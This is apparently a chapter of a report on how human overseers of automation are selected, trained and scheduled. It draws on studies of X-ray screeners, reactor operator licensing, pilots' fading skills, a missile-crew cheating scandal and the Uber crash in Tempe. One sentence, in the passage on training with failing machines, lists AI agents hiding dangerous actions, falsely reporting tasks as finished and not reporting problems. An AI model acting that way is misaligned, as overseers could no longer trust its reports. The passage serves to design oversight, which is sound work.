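
### Tests for X-ray screeners

Airports have the best evidence on selection, because they can compare test scores with results at work. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger described one such test, the X-Ray Object Recognition Test, in 2006. Applicants see 256 black-and-white X-ray images of bags for four seconds each, and half of the bags contain a gun or a knife. Nearly everyone knows what these look like, so the test doesn't depend on training. It measures whether people can recognise a weapon at an odd angle, underneath other objects or in a crowded bag. Hardmeier and colleagues argue that training improves this ability only partly, which is a good reason to hire people who already have it.

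Airports also use threat image projection (TIP), which inserts images of weapons and bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags. Among 86 working screeners, scores on the recognition test correlated 0.41 with how well they detected these images over 17 months. If the same correlation held for applicants, the average person hired from the top fifth of scorers would do better than about 72% of all applicants. Slightly more than a quarter of those hired would still do worse than the average applicant.

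Hardmeier and colleagues also compared 101 screeners whom an employer had hired using the test with 453 hired without it. All took a second test covering prohibited items from explosives to ivory. The first group did much better, even though they had about a year's experience and the others averaged nearly ten. But the first group was also much younger, with an average age of 35 against 49, and people were not assigned to the groups at random. Hiring method was associated with about 28% of the variation in scores before adjustment for age and experience, and about 7% after. The remaining advantage was on another computer test, and the researchers did not yet have a comparison of the two groups on planted images.

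In a later study, *Designing a test battery for the pre-assessment of aviation security screeners*, Daubner (2013) gave people with no training a revised version of the recognition test, then a few hours of practice with X-ray images. Their test scores strongly predicted how well they detected prohibited items afterwards (a standardised coefficient of 0.77). A test of finding triangles against a busy background, which resembles the job, did not predict this. The analysis included only 17 people, so the true strength of the relationship could be anywhere from moderate to very high.

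Most of this evidence comes from people with an interest in the test. Two of the three researchers who published the 2006 study, Hardmeier and Schwaninger, went on to run CASRA, the Swiss organisation that markets the test. CASRA's *Assessing the potential of future X-ray Screeners* advertises it on the grounds that some candidates never become proficient, even with extensive training.

CASRA has also published evidence that such a test can go out of date. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 23* (2020) reports a study of screeners who inspect aircraft hold luggage, where they look only for bombs. With flat images, the better screeners were quicker at perceptual tasks, had better visual memory and were better at rotating objects in their heads. With newer scanners that let screeners turn the image on the screen, detection was related to none of these abilities, only to the ability to visualise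 a three-dimensional object. The result is provisional, because the screeners were new to the 3D images and their employers had already selected them with the recognition test. Even so, an employer should check that its selection test still works whenever the machine changes, which for people who oversee AI models may be several times a year.

### Can a questionnaire find complacent people?

A questionnaire is much cheaper than a work sample and is sometimes informative. *Self-Rated Attention to Detail Predicts Threat Detection Performance in Security X-Ray Images* (2012) reports that people's ratings of their own attention to detail predicted their performance on a simulated screening task. For overseers, it matters more whether they would stop checking a machine that seems to work.

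Researchers long used a 1993 scale to measure how prone people are to complacency with automation. It asked, for example, whether people felt safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller, and some of its questions mentioned video recorders. The scale mostly measured trust in technology, but a person can trust a machine and still check it. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues wrote ten new statements about using and monitoring automation when busy, and 475 online workers rated how much they agreed with them.

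The answers formed two scales, one of five statements about handing work to automation and one of five about monitoring it, such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." Participants then imagined being very busy in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car, and predicted how often they would check the system. Those who thought monitoring less worthwhile predicted less checking, with a correlation of −0.38. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the wording of the questions makes the direction clear.) The scale about handing over work had almost no correlation with these predictions (−0.07), and the 1993 scale predicted them no better.

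The result is useful because it separates willingness to use automation from willingness to check it, so an employer has no reason to turn down applicants for liking automation. But the monitoring scale explains only about 14% of the differences in people's predictions, which they made minutes after saying what they thought of monitoring. Merritt and colleagues observed no actual checking and tested no professionals, and they call for studies that do both. Job applicants would also see at once which answers an employer wants. The scale might work better for starting a conversation with people who already have the job.

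### Attention or expertise?

All these tests concern how well people search, but an overseer also has to know what a failure looks like. Among the airport screeners, scores on the test of knowledge about prohibited items correlated 0.54 with detection of planted images, compared with 0.41 for the recognition test.

An overseer catches a failure only if they are paying attention when it happens and recognise it, so their hit rate is roughly the probability that they are attending multiplied by the probability that they recognise what they see. For example, a newcomer who pays attention 95% of the time but recognises only half of the failures they look at would catch about 48%. A bored expert who pays attention 60% of the time and recognises 90% would catch 54%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an employer gains most by improving whichever probability is lower, since even perfect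 attention would raise the newcomer's hit rate only to 50%.

The case for domain experts is strongest when nobody can list the failures in advance. A radiologist knows what the patient's anatomy should look like, so they can spot an error in a scan result that no training manual mentioned. Bomb screeners face a small version of this problem because improvised bombs have no standard shape. Daubner explains that screeners have to look for components, such as a detonator and a power source, and work out whether they belong together. Experts may also find it easier to overrule the machine, because colleagues are more likely to accept their decision.

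But experts are prone to the low-prevalence effect too. Such a job also wastes their skills, and Kerce identified unused skills as a major cause of boredom. If they only oversee, they lose the practice that made them experts, as Bainbridge warned.

The alternative is to train people specifically for oversight, as airports already do with screeners. Employers can choose screeners for visual ability rather than knowledge of weapons engineering, then teach them a limited range of threats. The first gains come quickly. In Daubner's study, an average of about four hours of practice over five weeks raised scores on a measure of sensitivity from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores of people who did not practise stayed at 0.64. Oversight specialists can also learn how one particular machine tends to fail, which years of practising medicine or law won't teach.

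Specialists make sense when an employer can train them on examples of the failures and when they can send doubtful cases to someone else, as screeners do when they have a bag searched by hand. If recognising a bad output takes years of professional knowledge, the overseer needs to be an expert, and the employer should let them keep practising their profession for part of the week. Many workplaces could combine the two, with specialists watching and experts on call. That only works if the specialists can tell when a case is beyond them, which an employer can test.

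### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 is mainly about design. The supplier must build the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

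The Act does not define competence, set a minimum hit rate or require a selection test. A hospital might argue that any radiologist is competent to oversee diagnostic software, or it might test whether its radiologists catch the software's errors, and Article 26 doesn't specify which is enough. The provision on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily change what people do. Mackworth's watchers did no better when he urged them to be especially attentive.

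Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users. The article doesn't specify whether the second person may know what the first decided, which affects how much protection a second check adds.

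The Act, which became law in 2024, set these duties to start on August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, at the latest. Employers should check the current text of the Act before relying on any of these dates.

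German law specifies who may oversee a driverless vehicle. Since 2021, the Road Traffic Act has allowed vehicles to drive in approved areas with nobody at the wheel, as long as a "technical supervisor" is available. The supervisor can work remotely and need not watch the vehicle continuously. When the vehicle can't continue on its own, it proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor must also be able to switch off the automated driving. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have a technical education, such as an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's diploma in a relevant field, as well as a driving licence and training on the system.

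These requirements are easier to verify than "necessary competence", but they fit only part of the job. An engineering background helps a supervisor understand a report of a failed sensor. It is less obviously useful for deciding whether a car can safely pull around a parked lorry, which any experienced driver can judge. Waymo's checks on driving history, colour blindness and spatial recognition are more relevant to such decisions. Neither a diploma nor a driving licence shows how quickly someone will respond to the first request in hours, or whether they will look properly before approving the manoeuvre.

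## How are overseers trained and examined for a failure they may never meet?

To operate an American nuclear reactor, a person must show that they can handle emergencies at that particular plant, most of which they will only ever meet in a simulator. The NRC's *Operator Licensing* reports that about 3,600 people hold licences to operate US power reactors. The NRC also publishes the share of applicants who pass.

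### Licensing a reactor operator

Reactor operators work the controls, and senior reactor operators supervise them. Applicants for either licence start with the plant's own training programme. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort* describes ten people who sat the senior licence exams at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2011. They came from a class of twenty that had started preparing nearly two years earlier.

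The NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators* describes the remaining steps to a licence. The employer certifies that the applicant has completed the training and is medically fit. Every applicant answers 75 multiple-choice questions, and senior applicants answer another 25. All of them also take an operating test, which consists of a walk through the plant and a demonstration in its simulator. The employer may write the exams, subject to the NRC's approval, but the NRC gives the operating test. The licence lasts six years and covers only that plant.

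The NRC requires licensed operators to complete a requalification programme that runs in two-year cycles. Each cycle includes refresher training, lessons on recently changed equipment, a comprehensive written exam and an annual operating test. The employer runs the programme and, when a licence comes up for renewal, certifies that the operator is competent and has completed it. After the first licence, the NRC therefore depends heavily on the employer's judgement.

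The exam covers rare failures in its simulator test. According to the NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024), this test generally has three to five scenarios, each with at least two "critical tasks". A critical task is an action the crew must take for the emergency plan to work, such as isolating a ruptured steam generator, which could otherwise release radioactive water. The exam's writers decide in advance what counts as failing the task. They might set a time limit or require the crew to finish before moving on to another procedure.

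Applicants work through the scenarios as a crew, but examiners grade each one individually. Under the NRC rules that took effect in 2022, an applicant loses three points for a critical error and fails the simulator test for making more than one. An examiner can also recommend failing someone for an error with serious safety consequences, even if their score would otherwise be high enough to pass.

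Grading individuals on a crew's performance can be difficult. In one test, an applicant worked through the emergency procedures too slowly to shut off the emergency cooling water in time. The examiners combined several errors into one critical error, but the NRC's reviewers later decided that the examiners should have judged each error separately and given the applicant lower scores.

Between April 2022 and June 2024, 97.5% of applicants passed the written exam, 99.7% passed the operating test and 97.1% passed overall. The rates may be this high because plants put forward only people who are ready, which would fit the smaller number who sat the exams at Vogtle. The test may also be too easy, and pass rates alone aren't enough to tell.

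In the NRC's own audit, staff examined 14 operating tests in detail and found two critical tasks that nobody could fail. In one, the crew would fail if it completed a certain step before doing the task, but the scenario made it impossible to complete that step first. Three of the tests had time limits with no obvious basis, and the only recorded justification for some of these limits was "agreement by management". The staff still judged the instructions adequate, but recommended that a future edition say explicitly that it must be possible to fail a critical task.

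Even with better scenarios, an applicant taking a simulator test would also know that something is about to go wrong. Because of the low-prevalence effect, someone could do very well in the simulator and still miss a fault on an ordinary night shift. This matters less in a control room, where alarms signal many faults, than in a job where the overseer has to spot the failure unaided. An employer needs to hide tests in daily work to find out whether people notice failures they do not expect.

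### Which skills fade?

Operators need simulators because their ordinary work gives them little practice at emergencies. How much practice they need depends on the skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment that trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

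Airline pilots hand over much of their flying to automation. To see how this affects their skills, Casner and colleagues had 16 working Boeing 747 pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. Only two ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that tells pilots how to steer. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer, although all had learned to do it.

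The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. With the autopilot and flight director off, they strayed off course in only one of 48 assignments during the arrival. They made somewhat more speed and altitude errors than on autopilot, but the differences could have been due to chance.

Navigation was much worse. Only one of the 16 got through an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where to give up the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all remembered how to work the radio equipment. They went wrong because they did not keep checking the chart for their position and next step, which the flight computer normally tracks for them.

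The last part of the experiment is closest to an overseer's job. The researchers secretly turned off the system that warns pilots about faulty instruments, then made three sets of instruments fail:

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
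| All airspeed indicators | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but far fewer dealt with it in time. When the altimeter failed, all five pilots who didn't check another altimeter left their assigned altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who did check. When the airspeed indicators failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. An employer who tests only whether overseers notice a failure would have passed nearly all of these pilots.

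The experiment can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had given them the same test years earlier. The conditions were also harder than on a real flight, since the copilot was told not to point out problems or suggest solutions. But the gap between hand flying and navigation fits the 1971 results, and a general lack of ability doesn't easily explain it.

Pilots whose minds wandered more often during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow along while the automation works, and lose them if they don't. If so, overseers could maintain their skills just by paying attention. But the study had 16 pilots and didn't control whose minds wandered, so pilots who were already weaker may also have been less attentive.

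Hand-flying skills may fade more than this experiment suggests. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand, and concludes that automation erodes fine motor skills. The two results are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only errors big enough to matter in operation, such as being more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, and could have missed a modest loss of precision.

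People who use AI may be losing skills in the same way. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them. The lawyer may eventually stop noticing when a draft leaves out something important. The article argues that better AI makes oversight weaker, and that people who oversee AI need regular practice without it, as pilots do.

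This is plausible, but the article offers no measurements of people before and after they started using AI. The pilots' results suggest that a programmer who stops writing code might still be able to type a correct line and notice that something in a program is odd, yet struggle to find the cause. To check this, researchers would have to test how well people work without AI, both before and after months of using it, and compare them with people who had kept working without it.

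Fewer errors can get through even when oversight is weaker, if the AI system itself has improved. Suppose a system makes ten serious errors a year and its overseer misses 20% of them, so two get through. If a better system makes one error a year and its out-of-practice overseer misses 60%, an average of 0.6 get through each year. The danger is that the employer still believes the overseer catches 80% of errors, and so gives the system riskier work.

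### Letting the machine fail in training

Practicing without the machine maintains the skills needed to take over from it, but doesn't teach people to check the machine while it is working. One way to teach this is to let trainees experience the machine's failures.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey), engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid's output against tank levels, flow rates and other readings, but had to click to see each one, so the experimenters could record which ones they checked.

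All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should check it. In training, the aid stayed silent during two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth and last.

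The students who had met silent faults in training looked at about 19 readings a minute while no alarm was sounding, compared with 14 for the other students. They kept this up through all nine faults that the aid handled correctly. Just telling people that a machine can fail evidently does little. When the aid first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only received a warning overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had met silent faults in training.

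The difference had nearly disappeared by the second silent fault, which the warned students overlooked only 22% of the time because they had learned from the first. The training had therefore taught what a single real failure would have taught anyway. That is still very valuable if the first real failure could destroy a plant, and an overseer who sees one failure a year has few chances to learn from experience.

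The training did not improve how students checked diagnoses. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with hardly any difference between the groups. Most of them had not checked enough, but about a fifth of those who made the mistake had looked at every reading that proved the aid wrong and followed its advice anyway.

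An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had produced the opposite pattern, as Bahner and colleagues explain. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at more readings when the aid reported no fault. In both experiments, people became suspicious only of the function that had failed. Trainees therefore need to see each of a machine's functions fail. For an AI agent, that might mean a dangerous action it presents as harmless, a false report that it has finished a task, and a problem it does not report.

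These experiments do not show how long the suspicion lasts. The students took the test on the same day as their training, and only 23 people's results counted in the later experiment. Many months of flawless operation might undo the effect. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The results on silent faults show that the right training can at least reduce some errors, but 18% is still a high miss rate for people who had met the same kind of failure a few hours earlier.

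### Known failures and new ones

Seven of the 16 pilots in Casner's study said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments during their airline's refresher training. They did no better than the others on any of the three instrument failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may practise only a few familiar failures.

Trainees who repeat the same drill can succeed without learning to diagnose anything. If every drill on a broken altimeter begins with the same warning message, a pilot can learn how to respond to that message without learning to compare altimeters. The pilot will look competent until an altimeter breaks and no message appears, which is what happened in the experiment. Similarly, trainees can pass an exam from memory if it uses the failures they practised in training.

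Real trouble may also look nothing like an emergency drill. In December 2022, operators starting up an American reactor withdrew the control rods too far and exceeded the plant's limit on how fast its power could rise. The company running the plant attributed this to inadequate monitoring of different indicators and a failure to establish which readings were critical. These operators had passed their licensing exams. They needed to compare one instrument with another, which many of the pilots had failed to do.

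A thorough understanding of the machine should help when no drill fits, because it lets people work out what a strange reading means. The NRC used to test this in a separate exam, with 50 questions on reactor theory, thermodynamics and components. It dropped that exam in 2021, and the main written exam now averages about seven such questions. After a formal objection from within the agency, the NRC began to track whether operators' knowledge was suffering. On the main exam's questions about these subjects, applicants who had taken the old exam averaged 88% and those who hadn't taken it averaged 86%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is somewhat reassuring, but a few multiple-choice questions can't show whether someone could use the theory in an unfamiliar emergency.

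The standard answer to a theory question can also be wrong for a particular plant. One exam reused a standard question about what a temperature sensor would show if its circuit broke. After the exam, the examiners learned that the plant's sensors had more complicated circuits and would behave differently, so anyone who had memorised the standard answer would have misread a real failure.

It would make sense for employers to vary the failures in training, switch off the usual alarms in some drills, and reserve a few failures for the exam. They should also grade whether people compare independent sources of information before they act, since that habit is useful in unforeseen failures. None of these experiments tested whether such a programme works better than ordinary drills, so an employer who adopts it should measure the results.

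### The missile crews' perfect scores

The US Air Force's nuclear missile crews also prepare for something that may never happen. These officers, most of them aged 22 to 27, keep land-based missiles ready to launch at all hours. Since they have never had to launch one in earnest, their commanders have to judge them by tests rather than results.

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that crew members at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly exams. Investigators had found test answers on officers' phones while looking into drug use. The exams tested how well officers could handle "emergency war orders", which the Flathead Beacon describes as messages about targeting and launching missiles.

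According to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), each crew member took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions. The pass mark was 90%, but officers felt they had to score 100%. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said commanders had sometimes used the scores alone to decide whom to promote. NPR (2014) reported that many officers tried to become instructors, which required perfect scores.

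Hardly anyone could have met that standard honestly for long. If errors are independent, an excellent officer who knows 99% of the answers will almost certainly pass any given 30-question test, but the chance of a perfect score is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. The chance of three perfect scores in a month is about 40%, and the chance of a perfect year, with 1,080 questions, is about one in 50,000. A record of perfect scores would therefore be stronger evidence of luck or cheating than of competence.

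Four officers were at the centre of the cheating and texted answers and pictures to others. The evidence went back to November 2011. By March 2014, investigators had confirmed 79 of the 88 cases they reviewed, at a base with roughly 200 missile crew members. Some of the 79 had cheated many times, some had cheated once, and some had only known about it and kept quiet.

The investigators concluded that commanders had put too much weight on test scores and tried to eliminate all human error through constant testing and inspection. Officers became afraid to reveal their weaknesses, so they could not work on them. Even sessions in the launch simulator had become evaluations, which left crews nowhere to make mistakes safely. The investigators summed this up as a loss of separation between training and evaluation.

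Commanders had also sent mixed messages about honesty. The Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership* quotes the investigators' finding that leaders demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for people who might fall short. In a survey of missile officers, 60.2% agreed to some extent that their squadron's leaders knew about improper behaviour. The investigation did not find that any commander had taken part in the cheating or known what specific forms it took. The Air Force still removed nine of Malmstrom's leaders, and the missile wing's commander resigned.

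According to the Air Force, nobody had needed to cheat to pass. *A year later* (Lowther, 2015) makes the same claim, though Lowther was on the investigating team and so was not an independent observer. After the scandal broke, nearly all the Air Force's missile officers retook the exam, and 95.6% of the 472 passed, about the same rate as in the past (*ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). This doesn't prove that every officer who cheated could have passed without help, but it suggests that cheating had not been hiding widespread incompetence.

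The extent of the cheating is less clear. The Air Force found no evidence of it at the other two missile bases, even though James called the cultural problems systemic. Officers who had cheated had little reason to admit it, and reporters at the briefing pointed out that investigators had searched phones at Malmstrom but had mainly relied on asking people at the other bases.

The Air Force first stopped recording scores other than pass or fail. It later replaced the monthly tests with an extra simulator session, where crews could practise their weak points without fear that a mistake would disqualify them. For formal evaluation, it planned to copy the system it uses for flying crews, a 17-month cycle of written tests, a simulated emergency and observation on a real mission. It also planned for officers to spend three years on missile crews and then three as instructors or evaluators, so that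 trainers would have more experience of the job.

When Lowther returned to the bases a year later and interviewed more than 50 people, the change was obvious, although some experienced officers worried that a new commander might reverse it. Lowther did not report whether the crews had become better at handling launch orders or simulated emergencies.

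## What keeps people alert during a shift?

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous review of cabin baggage X-rays. They must then spend at least ten minutes away from the images, either resting or doing another job, such as searching passengers. The equivalent limit for hold baggage applies only when images arrive without interruption.

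Few overseers work under a rule this exact. Its precision has let researchers test it, but they have had less success finding out where it came from. An airport security expert told Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023, *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*) that it probably came from vigilance research in the tradition of Mackworth's clock. In 2015, American screeners could work at the machine for up to 30 minutes, then spent about an hour away from it. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015, *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*) could not trace the origin of that limit either.

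Speed and colleagues doubted that Mackworth's results apply to X-ray screening. In classic vigilance experiments, the signal disappears within a second or two, so anyone who looks away can miss it. A bomb in a suitcase stays on the screen until the screener moves the belt, and the screener can run the belt backwards to look again. The work also has pauses, such as when a screener asks a colleague for advice or waits for a passenger to pick up a bag.

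### Testing the 20-minute rule

In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners examine simulated images of cabin baggage for 60 minutes. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Performance did not decline in either group. The breaks made screeners less distressed but no better at detection. According to the 2023 paper, screeners got faster over the hour and raised fewer false alarms after the first 20 minutes, which suggests a stricter response criterion.

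The 2023 study ran for four months at a real airport. The researchers randomly assigned screeners to one of two groups and analysed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. Of these, 22 could work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 kept to about 20 minutes. Together they examined 436,512 images of passengers' bags in a quiet room near the checkpoint. The group with longer sessions caught 85.5% of the planted images that the airport already used, and the other group caught 85.7%.

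Within the longer sessions, the hit rate held steady when screeners had few or an average number of images to examine per minute, and fell only when they had many. At every load, screeners gradually spent less time on each image and sent slightly fewer bags for a hand search. They seem to have been saving effort rather than running out of mental resources. Only 15% of the images came at a high load, so the fall made little difference to the airport's overall hit rate.

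These results don't show that an hour at the screen is safe. Screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the people still working after 50 minutes were probably those who felt able to continue. The two groups were also small, and hit rates varied among screeners with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of four points.

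An earlier field study, Meuter and Lacherez (2016), gives more reason for caution. It analysed planted threat images at an airport where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. According to Buser and colleagues, the hit rate stayed stable when screeners handled few images, but when they handled more than 5.4 a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The share of planted threats they missed therefore more than doubled, from 6% to 13%, and most of the increase came after the 20 minutes that the European rule allows.

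Detection declines somewhat even within 20 minutes. *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 642,035 planted images that 1,482 screeners judged over two years at a European airport. Hit rates fell during a session, and fell faster at high load. The paper's statistical model implies a drop of roughly one percentage point over a 20-minute session. The 2023 study had only about a hundredth as many planted images from its longer sessions, which could explain why it found no clear decline at ordinary loads.

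In both field studies, differences between individual screeners mattered far more than time at the screen. In the 2023 study, those differences explained about five times as much of the variation in hit rates as time at the screen, load, date and hour of the day combined. An airport that wants to miss fewer weapons would probably gain more from better selection and training than from shorter sessions.

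### Why a regulator might keep it

Buser and colleagues suggest that airports could eventually extend sessions to 30 or 40 minutes if trials at other airports and at busier checkpoints give similar results. Longer sessions would make staffing easier. If screeners had nothing else to do in their ten minutes away, an airport would need three screeners for every two machines with 20-minute sessions, and five for every four with 40-minute sessions. The actual reduction in staff would be smaller, because screeners usually spend those minutes on another job that somebody has to do.

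A regulator could accept all this evidence and still keep the limit. The decline is worst when a checkpoint is busy, which is also when a supervisor has most reason to ask a tired screener to continue. With a fixed limit, the screener has a clear reason to refuse, and an inspector can check compliance from login records. A rule based on workload would fit the evidence better, but someone would have to track the workload, which can change within minutes.

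A limit that is too loose also does more harm than one that is too strict, because a bomb may get onto an aircraft, while a strict limit makes airports pay for some extra staff. But that argument would justify a five- or ten-minute limit just as well. The figures from Meuter and Lacherez are a better defence of a limit near 20 minutes on busy lanes. The case for it is weak on quiet lanes, where regulators could reasonably allow trials of 30- to 40-minute limits.

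### Forty minutes in Tempe

A time limit would not have solved the problem in Tempe. Streaming records show that a television show was already playing on the driver's account before Uber's test car reached a public road, and was still playing 39 minutes later when the car hit the pedestrian. The NTSB found that, while the car was moving, the driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was. On the lap before the crash, the driver looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

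In the last three minutes the driver looked down 23 times. The final look began just before the software first detected the pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected her | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her, but classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicted that she would continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
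| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency, then held back braking for one second without an alert | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Began to steer |

An attentive driver could have seen the woman the car hit at least 3.9 seconds before impact, as the car came out of a curve, and could have stopped in time by braking hard about two seconds before impact. The driver told investigators that their personal phone was in a bag and that they had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no input for 19 minutes.

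The NTSB called the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The driver had had the chance to sleep for seven hours the night before and more than 12 hours on each of the two previous nights, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. The driver had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. Even if watching television at the wheel is misconduct whatever the machine's record, Uber had a problem with the job as well as with the people, because it had already caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine.

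Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars. Until the autumn of 2017, one person sat behind the wheel while another sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, following the car's path and recording unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler, and Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, kept two people in the car. The NTSB concluded that Uber's change had given the remaining operator more to do and removed a layer of protection.

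A camera in the car recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. The driver had received an award for performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, criteria that don't measure whether a person is watching the road.

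The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the federal road safety regulator to require safety reports from companies testing automated cars and to assess whether their plans included adequate monitoring of operators' attention. It asked Arizona to require an application that included a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the application before the state allowed testing. It asked the association of state vehicle authorities to urge other states to do the same, and asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. None of the recommendations limited the length of an operator's watch or required a second operator.

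Uber resumed testing in December 2018 after putting the second person back in the car, limiting time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift with a compulsory break after two, and installing cameras that respond when the driver looks away. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem. Uber resumed on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour, so there was little chance to see whether the changes worked.

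Better automatic braking might have done more than any of this. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off in self-driving mode because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated its braking system with 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. This illustrates Bainbridge's point about failures that unfold within seconds. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

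### Breaks, rotation and who chooses them

Breaks clearly helped Mackworth's watchers, but there is little evidence that scheduled breaks help screeners catch more. In the 2020 experiment, breaks reduced distress but did not change detection. The airport study compared changing jobs or resting after about 20 minutes with doing so after about 35, and found no difference in detection. It could not separate the effect of resting from that of changing jobs, because screeners did one or the other. Employers may still have good reasons to rotate people, such as reducing eye strain or keeping them practised at several jobs.

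Some people tire sooner than others, so letting them choose their own breaks is an attractive alternative to a fixed schedule. Buser and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues in which novices searched simulated bags for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of work, another took a five-minute break, and a third stopped whenever they liked. Performance did not differ between the groups. At the airport, the screeners who could choose when to stop reported more engagement than those on the 20-minute schedule, but no less distress. In a survey, 15 of them said on average that screening became difficult after 39 minutes and that the ideal session length was 32 minutes.

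Screeners who can choose when to stop may still work too long, however. In the 129 sessions they ended for reasons of their own, they did not stop sooner when the load was high, which was when their hit rate fell. They kept going slightly longer, although that could be chance. A sensible policy would let people stop early but still set a maximum session length, with a shorter one for busy periods.

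A quieter room improved detection in the largest of these studies. The same screeners worked sometimes at the checkpoint, among queues and conveyor belts, and sometimes in a separate room. Latscha and colleagues estimated that the room raised the hit rate by 1.14 percentage points, which meant about 9% fewer misses. Their data did not include false alarms, so screeners may have just been more willing to send a bag for searching when they couldn't see the queue. The hit rate also fell as quickly over time in the quiet room as it did at the checkpoint.

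### Something else to do

Giving people an extra task can help them stay alert when nothing is happening, but how well this works depends on whether the task takes their eyes or thoughts away from the machine. A telephone call in the middle of a watch revived Mackworth's watchers, but, according to Speed and colleagues, also having to listen for a call made them worse at watching. People can return to the display after an interruption, whereas a second thing to monitor competes for their attention throughout the watch, much as the extra jobs did in Parasuraman's flight simulator. Uber's tablet also created a competing task, because the driver had to look for events worth recording and tap the screen while watching the road.

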